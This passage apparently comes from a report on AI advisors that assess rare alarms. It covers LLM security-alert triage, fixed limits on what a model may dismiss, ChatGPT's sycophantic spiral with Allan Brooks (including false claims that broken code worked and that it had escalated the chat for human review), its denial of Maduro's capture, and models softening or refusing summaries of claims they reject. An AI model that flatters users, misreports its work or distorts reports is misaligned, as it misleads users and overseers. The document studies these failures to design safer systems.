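Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, describe a system that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps only versions that miss no threats among 100 past alerts. If no version qualifies, people handle all the alerts. They tested the chosen instructions on later alerts of four kinds from a large company's security centre. On average over three runs, the system missed no threats for three kinds but missed 19% for the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs. The same model without the instructions missed 23%.

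The 100 past alerts of that fourth kind had included 40 threats. Catching all 40 would normally suggest a miss rate below about 7%, but not here, because the system had chosen its instructions using those same cases and conditions may have changed since. For two other kinds, the past alerts contained only eight or nine threats, too few to establish a low miss rate.

### Weaker models believe alerts, stronger ones can dismiss too many

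Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models 135 alerts, each with a file of the network traffic behind it:

| Model | False alarms it believed, of 80 | Attacks it dismissed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 12 | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o-mini classed 81 of the 135 alerts as real. GPT-5 recognised every false alarm but missed slightly more attacks than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models did not have to find the relevant traffic first, which may be one reason these results are much better than those from ALERT-BENCH.

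Strong models did much worse on real alerts from Windows computers. Khanna and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, without special training, recognised 97% of the harmless alerts but only 47% of the malicious ones. These models already received a record of each alert, so trouble searching can't explain the misses. The records sometimes lacked information, and general knowledge may not be enough to tell what is normal on a particular company's computers.

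Khanna's team trained a smaller model on 388,336 alerts that analysts had labelled. A second model read its reasoning and estimated whether each verdict was right. The analysts would let the system dismiss alerts automatically if 98% of the dismissals were correct. On the data used to set the threshold, the system met this standard while dismissing 80% of the harmless alerts. On alerts from the following week, only 90.8% of its dismissals were correct, so the share of dismissed alerts that were malicious rose from one in 50 to one in 11. A simpler model that gave a verdict without reasoning was still correct in 98.3% of its dismissals, but it dismissed only 22% of the harmless alerts.

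### Recall within an alert budget

Recall is the share of attacks that a system finds. A system can raise its recall by sending analysts more alerts than they can read, so *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, measures recall within an alert budget. It ranks the alerts from most to least suspicious and calculates the share of attacks found by the point where false alarms reach the budget, which was ten a day in these tests.

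This measure can reverse the ranking of detection methods. Simple pattern matching found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within the budget of ten, it found none, while a method that combined weak signals about connected people, devices and programs found 71%.

The stopping point depends on knowing which alerts were false, so it overstates how well a system would perform with a threshold set beforehand. When Canale fixed the thresholds in advance, the best methods kept nearly the same recall but exceeded the budget in two to four of seven test runs.

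Canale ran these tests in a simulation of a 200-person company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation had 35 to 49 attacks a day, far more than in reality, and its logs were unusually complete. The result was much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Canale's systems found the simulated intruders only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

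In the simulation, Canale then let a language model dismiss alerts. The detectors had found 39 attacks over a day and a half:

| Who could dismiss alerts | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Without limits on dismissals, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. An attack counts as lost only if the model dismissed every alert about it. At the illustrative costs used earlier, Gemini 4 saved about 220 units in checks, while the attacks it lost cost 120,000 units. The samples are too small to show which model is better.

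### Attacks that the model has not seen before

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to dismiss alerts about new kinds of attack. Canale first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct decisions, leaving ten attack types out of the training data. The model wrongly dismissed 36% of the 83 alerts about those types. After reinforcement learning, it dismissed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. More imitation training in place of reinforcement learning cut the figure to 13%.

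The reward is a likely cause, since it favoured dismissing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. Canale could not confirm this, because the model's stated confidence was 90% for every answer. However, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful dismissals from 27% to 16% in a single run where training had covered every attack type.

Ordinary classifiers have similar trouble. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on several kinds of web attack, leaving out one kind at a time. One omitted kind was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files that a website should keep private. One detector, ModernBERT, escalated 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on that kind, but only 50% to 81% when it had not. It gave many of the unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% chance of being real, so its confidence scores did not show that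 it was unreliable on them.

Two general-purpose models, Jev and Clef, did better even though they weren't trained on any of the attacks for the test. Both escalated at least 97.6% of each kind of attack while escalating 5% of harmless requests. But the attacks are well known, and the models' original training may have included them. When the models were limited to escalating 0.1% of harmless requests, Clef caught as few as 68% of the attacks of one kind. An advisor for rare disasters would usually need a limit at least that strict.

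### Limiting what a model may dismiss

Canale's final system restricts the language model with a fixed policy. An alert goes straight to an analyst if the detectors give it a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model can dismiss other alerts only if its reported confidence is at least 90%. Attackers can influence a model that dismisses alerts, so a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement is a useful safeguard.

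In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided, and it dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further runs, the model dismissed four attacks, so the first result was partly luck.

The improvement came mainly from better detectors, not from the policy. These detectors usually raised several alerts about each attack, so an attack could stay flagged even if the model dismissed one of them. In one run, Gemini 4 left 37% of all attacks flagged with the earlier detectors and 67% with the better ones, with the same number of false alarms. Without the limits on dismissal, the final system would have missed only four more attacks across the first three runs.

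The confidence requirement is useless if the model's stated confidence never varies. The small model always stated 90%, so it met the requirement every time. After its first round of imitation training, it lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision.

Under Canale's policy, the highest-risk alerts skip the model. A disaster advisor would need a different version, because even its most confident alarms need checking. The model could comment on every alarm, while the fixed policy stops it from withholding any that the detectors rate as high-risk.

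## Chat assistants that invent emergencies or deny real ones

The models in the security tests judged alerts from other software. In May 2025, ChatGPT invented an emergency in conversation with a user, and in January 2026 it denied a real one that a user had seen in the news.

### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days, he spent 300 hours in conversation with it and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could take down the internet. The New York Times analysed the transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints its account.

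ChatGPT praised Brooks's vague idea about numbers that change over time as revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

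The discovery became an emergency when Brooks asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to crack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success and urged him to warn people. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies, and only a mathematician at an American agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

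Brooks finally described the work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it replied that the discovery was not real. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he told Michigan Public (2026) that the experience had given him suicidal thoughts.

Brooks then wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said it had marked the conversation for human review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found this so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained that ability. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not. Futurism reports that when Brooks demanded proof,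 ChatGPT told him his complaints had automatically triggered a moderation flag, though it had no way of knowing whether they had.

In a real emergency, an advisor's false claim that it has passed on an alarm could be worse than no claim, because the user may stop looking for another way to raise the alarm. An advisor should say it has passed on an alarm only after the software that sends alarms has confirmed it.

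### The checks ChatGPT did not make

ChatGPT never estimated how rarely amateurs make such discoveries. It listed only self-taught geniuses who had succeeded, but the right comparison group is everyone without training who believes they have broken standard encryption. Suppose one such person in a million is right.

The claim was also easy to test. Someone else could have encrypted a short message with a new key and asked Brooks to recover it. He would have had practically no chance without a working method, so success would have outweighed even odds of a million to one against his claim. Such a test also keeps people from dismissing a real discovery because of who made it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told the Times that language models often cheat when someone asks them for code to verify a claim, so the test has to run outside the conversation.

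The experts' silence was poor evidence either way, since busy people ignore most letters of this kind. ChatGPT counted it as confirmation.

Most of the apparent evidence was ChatGPT's own earlier text. It wrote more than a million words to Brooks's 90,000, or over 90% of the conversation. Suppose he had treated each of its 50 reassurances as weak but independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they would multiply the odds that the mathematics was sound by 2⁵⁰, from a million to one against to about a billion to one in favour. But if ChatGPT would have reassured him whether or not the mathematics was sound, each reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and all 50 leave the odds unchanged.

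### How a long conversation reinforces itself

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has called an idea revolutionary, its next reply builds on that description.

The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the transcript and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. But Gemini's reply had been skeptical of the whole story when Brooks described it in a new conversation. The test was informal, but it suggests that the context mattered more than the choice of model.

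The user is part of the feedback loop too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true view and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a fact that changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. The user becomes over 99% sure of the false view once the chatbot has given twelve more facts for it than for the true one.

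If the chatbot picks its facts impartially, fewer than 1% of users end up that sure of the false view. If it is fully sycophantic, always picking or inventing whatever best supports the user's latest opinion, half do. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it can still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helps only partly. The simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, but it suggests that an advisor should have to report the best evidence against an alarm as well as the evidence for it.

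In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Because these cases had gone badly, the figure does not describe ordinary use.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas at about 2 a.m. and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had done this. It published the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

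Extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* show ChatGPT denying the event with the words "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and offered reasons for the user's supposed confusion, including sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and a mix-up between sanctions and military action. Perplexity also rejected the premise. Claude doubted it at first, then searched the web and corrected itself. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* points out that Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

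Much like a plausibility flag, ChatGPT's answer gave a verdict and reasons for it. A careful reader might well have had similar doubts, since EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that many of the pictures in circulation were forgeries. But ChatGPT only listed things that could mislead a user, without checking whether any of them had, and news organisations had already reported the capture.

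### Why an old prior misleads

The training data for the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used ended in September 2024, about 16 months before the raid. That data would contain no report of the raid whether or not it took place, so the absence of a report was not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The facts the model had learned in training had also become less certain. If a president has a 10% chance of losing office in any year, he has about a 13% chance of losing it within 16 months. An unqualified answer that he is still in power treats the model's cutoff date as today's date.

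A raid to capture a president is much rarer than an ordinary loss of office. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 750 over the 16 months. If a user is 100 times as likely to ask why it happened when it has, the question alone raises the probability to about 12%. That is too low to accept the premise, but far too high to deny it flatly when a search takes seconds.

Suppose also that a search made a few hours after a real raid finds reliable reports nine times in ten, and almost never finds them when there was no raid. If the assistant found reports, a raid would be almost certain. If it found none, the probability would fall from 12% to about 1.3%, and the assistant could truthfully reply that it had found no reports as of that hour.

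ChatGPT could search the web, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain its mistake. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how researchers at Columbia University asked it the same question on 5 January, and it searched and answered correctly. Since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the researchers concluded that the problem was how the system determines when to search. Marcus, who got correct answers within hours, suspects that OpenAI had patched this particular question. Both explanations fit the evidence without suggesting that the model's knowledge had changed.

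A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system spent less computation on the answer. If the system flagged the question because it was strange, it did less checking on a question that needed extra checking.

A model may also be wrong about how old its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models sometimes give a cutoff date that is too early, while also making up events from long after their real cutoff. It adds that even models with search may not detect that a question depends on the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) mentions a Google model that described December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. The software around the model should therefore supply both today's date and the cutoff date.

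### Checks that work in both directions

A general instruction to be more sceptical might have helped Brooks, but it would have made ChatGPT more likely to deny Maduro's capture. An instruction to trust users more would have had the opposite effect. In both cases the assistant lacked outside evidence.

A fresh conversation is not enough to supply it. Gemini apparently judged Brooks's story by its implausibility alone, which is also how ChatGPT came to deny the capture. Gemini was right because amateurs almost never break encryption, but it would probably have given the same answer to the rare one who had. An advisor could combine a fresh context with a search for evidence:

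1. Software collects the outside evidence for the alarm, with the source and date of each item, and leaves out the advisor's own earlier conclusions.
2. A new session of the model receives this evidence, today's date and the model's cutoff date.
3. The new session estimates the probability that the alarm is real, and names the search, sensor reading or test that could change the estimate most.
4. The advisor carries out that check before it calls the alarm implausible. If it can't, it delivers the alarm as unchecked.

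Software should collect the material because a model deep in a long conversation may write a summary that assumes its conclusion is correct. If Brooks had asked ChatGPT to summarise the work for Gemini, the summary might have included a successful test that never took place.

Starting a new session does harm if it discards real observations. An epidemic may become visible only over weeks of separate reports, none alarming by itself, so the new session needs every outside report, however old.

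### What developers have changed

OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly to be less sycophantic, and introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that OpenAI also encourages users to start new chats. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT can pass single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model. This routing might not have helped Brooks for most of the three weeks, since many of his messages were about mathematics. Anthropic told the Times that it was working on making Claude treat users' theories critically.

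A monitor outside the conversation might have detected the problem earlier. Adler tested 200 messages from the Brooks transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. These rates are high, but judging whether the classifiers would work as an alarm would also require knowing how often they mark messages in harmless conversations.

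OpenAI has since described using AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, which are about twice as likely as others to break its rules for model behaviour. However, Brooks was excited for much of his delusion, so a search for worsening mood might have found his case only near the end.

### Tests of newer models

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, gave models excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model wrote the next reply, and another model judged whether it showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief:

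| Source of the reply | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The fairest measure of progress is the fall from GPT-4o's 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6%. The original replies look worse partly because the researchers had picked excerpts that contained harmful behaviour. Progress was uneven, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4, while adding 100 earlier messages from the conversation raised its rate by about 4 percentage points. The test starts in the middle of a delusion, so it can't show whether a newer model would have encouraged one from the start.

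*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the start of 16-turn conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce this support, but asking it to assess whether the user was delusional and then recommend how to respond did. This suggests that asking an advisor specifically whether the premise is true works better than a general request to be careful. However, 16 turns is short compared with the more than 5,000 exchanges between Brooks and ChatGPT, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model.

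Results also depend on where and when researchers run the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API, the connection that software developers use and most researchers test. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still rarely challenged the user. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website. When the researchers repeated a test through the same API two months later, the behaviour had reversed. Developers of an advisor therefore need to test the finished product and retest it after each update.

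There is much less evidence about whether newer assistants still deny real events. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's capture three months later. That is one user's experience, and the correct answer of 5 January was also a single trial. Measuring how often assistants make this mistake would take many questions about events after the training cutoff. Some of the events would have to be invented, because an assistant that accepted every premise would otherwise get a perfect score.

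## Wording the doubt and getting it to the person who acts

In October 2025, officials in a Maryland school district correctly judged an alarm to be false within two minutes, but armed police responded anyway. The officials' doubt never reached the people who acted.

### The Kenwood High School alert

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for objects resembling guns. On the evening of 20 October, it raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

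| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The police department therefore helped to cancel the alert, yet 17 minutes later its first officer arrived in response to it.

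According to The Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to a video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. School staff said principals had received in-person training, but produced no attendance records.

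The report found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as to the bag. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflective surface contributed.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched them. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) also alleges that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

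The students allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. According to the inspector general's more specific figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, 10,000 initial detections would lead to about 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would need police. Some of the alerts that didn't need police showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. But anyone who took "90%" as the chance that police were needed would have been badly misled.

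Raising the software's threshold would reduce such alerts but could cause it to miss real guns. In another lawsuit against Omnilert, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the system failed to detect the gunman's weapon, though no court has established that claim.

### Where the doubt was lost

The district's record of past alerts and the reviewers' decision both gave it good reason to doubt the alert. The principal may also have had doubts. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a blog post with no named author, states that her text to the school's police officer reportedly called the object "maybe not" a gun. If so, her doubt didn't reach the first officer either, since he or she was responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

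The principal missed the cancellation partly because it arrived as a separate message. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Bureau of AI goes further and argues that a cancellation should change the original alert wherever it appears. That would probably have helped here, since the principal was looking at the video when she missed it. A sender can't change a text message after it arrives, but the message can link to a page that shows the alert's current status.

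The other cause was that someone outside the review could start a police response. The district sends alerts to principals for awareness only, but a principal who sees a possible gun will want to act. Anyone who can call the police about an alert needs to see the alert's review status first, and so does the dispatcher who takes the call.

Bureau of AI also proposes making a reviewer's decision to hold an alert binding. This would prevent a repeat of the Kenwood incident, but it would be dangerous if the reviewers missed a real gun. It seems safer to let the principal call the police anyway, as long as she also tells them the alert was cancelled. The officers would then know that she was worried and that three reviewers had seen no threat.

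### What a useful flag contains

A plausibility flag should give the person on duty enough information to act without having to work out what the doubt means. It has six parts, shown here for an imaginary school camera alarm:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal as received | "Gun detected, score 90%." Camera 12, front entrance, 7:04 p.m. |
| Corrected probability | Probably a false alarm. Of the last 1,200 alerts with an object in view this briefly, 12 showed a gun. |
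| Reason for doubt | The object was in view for less than a second, and a hand covered part of it. |
| What would settle it | A clear view of the student's hands from camera 14. The duty officer is checking now. |
| How long that takes | Two minutes. Result due by 7:06. |
| What to do meanwhile | Keep people inside and away from the front entrance. Call the police at once if anyone sees a gun or hears a shot. If there is no result by 7:07, report the alarm to them as unconfirmed. |

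The 90% stays in the flag because it is part of the detector's output and an engineer may need it later to trace a fault. The label "score" and the record on the next line should keep readers from mistaking it for the probability that a gun is present.

The record also has to match the reason for doubt. The figure of 12 in 1,200 comes from alerts based on an equally brief view, so it already accounts for the brevity. If it came from all alerts, readers would have to adjust it down themselves, and they might lower it too much or not at all.

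The interim instructions should favour steps that are easy to undo. Keeping people indoors for two minutes does little harm if the alarm is false and may save lives if it is real, whereas sending armed officers to confront a teenager can do irreversible harm. The deadline keeps an alarm from being dismissed because someone forgot to check it.

A bad version of the same flag would read, "A possible weapon may have been detected. AI systems can make mistakes, so please use your judgement." The warning would apply equally to every alert the system raised. It gives no probability and no reason for doubt, and each of 15 recipients could assume another was checking.

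It would be worse for the advisor to decide that the object is harmless, send nothing and record "no weapons detected". One in 100 alerts of this kind shows a real gun, and nobody would look at that one. Nobody could later count the advisor's mistakes either, because the log would not include the signal. Even when an alarm is so improbable that the advisor is right to send nothing, it should log what it received and why it stayed silent.

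### Why the probability should be a number

People read words such as "unlikely" in very different ways. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpret the UN climate panel's terms, such as "very unlikely", which the panel defines as a probability below 10%. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

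Words are also too imprecise for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" covers both a 3% chance and a 0.01% chance, but under the illustrative costs used earlier for the advisor's three actions, the best action is a check at 3% and silence at 0.01%.

Whole numbers such as "12 of 1,200" also seem easier to reason with than percentages. *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles on problems like the one about the detector with 11 alarms. About 4% of answers were correct when the problem gave percentages, compared with 24% when it gave counts. Even with counts, about three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so the advisor should do the calculation itself. In these studies, people worked out a probability rather than reading a finished one, so the results only indirectly support using counts in flags.

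Developers may worry that people will distrust an advisor that admits doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a similar worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. However, the experiments used published facts and figures, and nobody had to act on them within minutes.

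Some ways of expressing doubt may have little effect on what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Standard disclaimers are also impersonal, so their effects may be similarly weak. Even with the first-person phrases, people still accepted some wrong answers.

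### Graded alarm displays

A graded display shows how likely each alarm is to be real, for instance by colour. In the earlier training example, 20 of 1,000 alarms were real, and the advisor could put 18 of those 20 in a group of 116 that it rated more likely to be real. A person with time for 116 checks would find 18 real emergencies by checking that group, but only about two by picking alarms at random.

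Experiments suggest that people can use such grades, though not always. In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while watching a numerical display for signals. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, by colour or by the wording of a spoken message. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

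Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and plain alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, again with people doing two tasks at once. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and did better at both tasks. Being able to check alarms against the raw data helped people handle them better with either system, but checking made them worse at the other task only when the alarms were plain. Results were best when people had graded alarms and could check them, and a plausibility flag is meant to offer both.

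In *Dual-task performance consequences of imperfect alerting associated with a cockpit display of traffic information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task resembling flight control while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. However, a three-level alert worked no better than a two-level one. An extra level can help only if its alarms differ enough in probability to justify a different response. All three experiments were short simulations in which signals were far more common than real disasters are.

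A grade should also measure only one thing, so a display for rare disasters should show the probability separately from the possible harm. A red light alone could mean either. Doctors overrode more of van der Sijs's drug alerts, mentioned earlier, once they showed how serious the harm could be. The Soviet display of 1983 mixed the two measures, since its wording grew graver while the evidence barely changed.

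### When a model softens the report

A language model that doubts an alarm may tone down the alarm instead of stating its doubt. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do something similar when they summarise documents.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which the model would believe in one and reject in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The models had to summarise what the document claimed, whether or not it was true. A second model judged a summary faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. It judged a summary unfaithful if, for example, the summary changed "confirmed" to "alleged" or reversed the claim without saying so.

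Every model summarised claims less faithfully when it disagreed with them, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarised 99% of the claims it agreed with but only 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Models showed almost no gap on political and historical questions where they had no firm belief. An implausible alarm is therefore the sort of report a model is most likely to distort, because the alarm conflicts with a strong belief that such things don't happen.

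Readers would notice some of these failures, such as refusals. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to write the summary in 46.6% of cases and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The failures of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, were much harder to notice. It reversed 6.2% of the safety claims after training on examples written for it, and 46.9% after further training on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Its rate of hedging barely changed between the two stages.

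Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, they were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts. The usual fault was hedging, and only two of 4,592 responses reversed a claim. The posts were less forceful than the invented studies, which may explain why the models distorted them less severely.

Softening an alarm is dangerous because the reader can't tell where the doubt comes from. Suppose a detector with a likelihood ratio of 100 reports an outbreak when the base rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the outbreak is real is about 9%. If the advisor changes "outbreak detected" to "possible unusual activity", the epidemiologist may assume that the detector's evidence was weak, treat the signal as having a likelihood ratio of only 10, and then allow for the base rate as well. The estimate drops to about 1% because the advisor and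 the epidemiologist both discounted the same alarm.

Telling the model to report faithfully does not reliably fix the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues added such an instruction, the median model improved by 8.8 points, but five of 15 got worse. One reason was that the instruction prohibited adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and put its disagreement in a separate disclaimer. When it could no longer add disclaimers, its rate of faithful summaries fell by 26.3 points in one category of sensitive claims. An advisor told to "report only what the sensor detected" could similarly lose its only honest way to express doubt.

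Asking the models to reason first widened the gap for some of them, from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Retraining helped more. When Zahraei's team rebuilt one model's training pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

For an alarm, a simpler solution is to have ordinary software copy the sensor's message exactly, so the language model never needs to rewrite it. The software fills in the first part of the flag, and the model writes its doubts in a separate field that can't alter the original. Even when the task was to copy a document's conclusion almost word for word, Claude Sonnet's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. The study tested documents rather than alarms, and its models are no longer the newest, but this design is easy enough to be worth using even if later models prove more faithful.

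### One more thing to ignore

People who already receive too many alarms may skip the flags as well. This is a valid objection to adding flags if nearly every alarm carries the same one, and the only remedy then is to raise fewer alarms. Flags are worth adding when the advisor can distinguish alarms with a 10% chance of being real from those with a 0.1% chance.

The objection also depends on the flag being an extra message, as it was at Kenwood, where the principal missed it. Putting the flag in the alarm itself adds no messages, and updating that alarm with each new finding can reduce their number. The probability should come first, in a line short enough to read aloud over the telephone, such as "Unconfirmed, probably false, 1 chance in 100, check due 7:06". People who want the reasons can open the rest.

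Flagged alarms also don't need to go to as many people. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive its alerts. A flagged alarm could go first to the one person who can check it, and to others only if the check confirms it or runs late. That person might be away from the screen or dismiss the alarm out of habit, so the software should require a recorded result and pass the alarm to a second person if none arrives by the deadline.

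Recording a result doesn't prove that anyone looked, as shown by the hospital doctors who picked meaningless reasons for overriding alerts. A better safeguard is to ask for a detail that only someone who checked would know, such as what the student was holding on camera 14. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it is practical only if the flagged alarms fit within the alert budget.

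## Testing whether the doubt is well placed

Even a clearly worded flag does harm if the alarm it marks as implausible is real. Before anyone relies on an advisor's flags, its developers need to know how often it flags false alarms, how often it flags real ones, and what people do in each case.

### Building the test cases

The test needs four kinds of alarm:

- real rare events, such as recorded outbreaks
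- ordinary false alarms from past logs
- false alarms that testers cause by putting a known fault, such as duplicated records, into good data
- real events that look implausible, such as an attack with only five missiles

Real events that look implausible are the hardest to collect, so testers may leave them out. Every strange alarm in the test would then be false, and an advisor could get a perfect score by flagging whatever looks strange. Some of the injected faults should also produce ordinary-looking alarms, as the training tape did in 1979.

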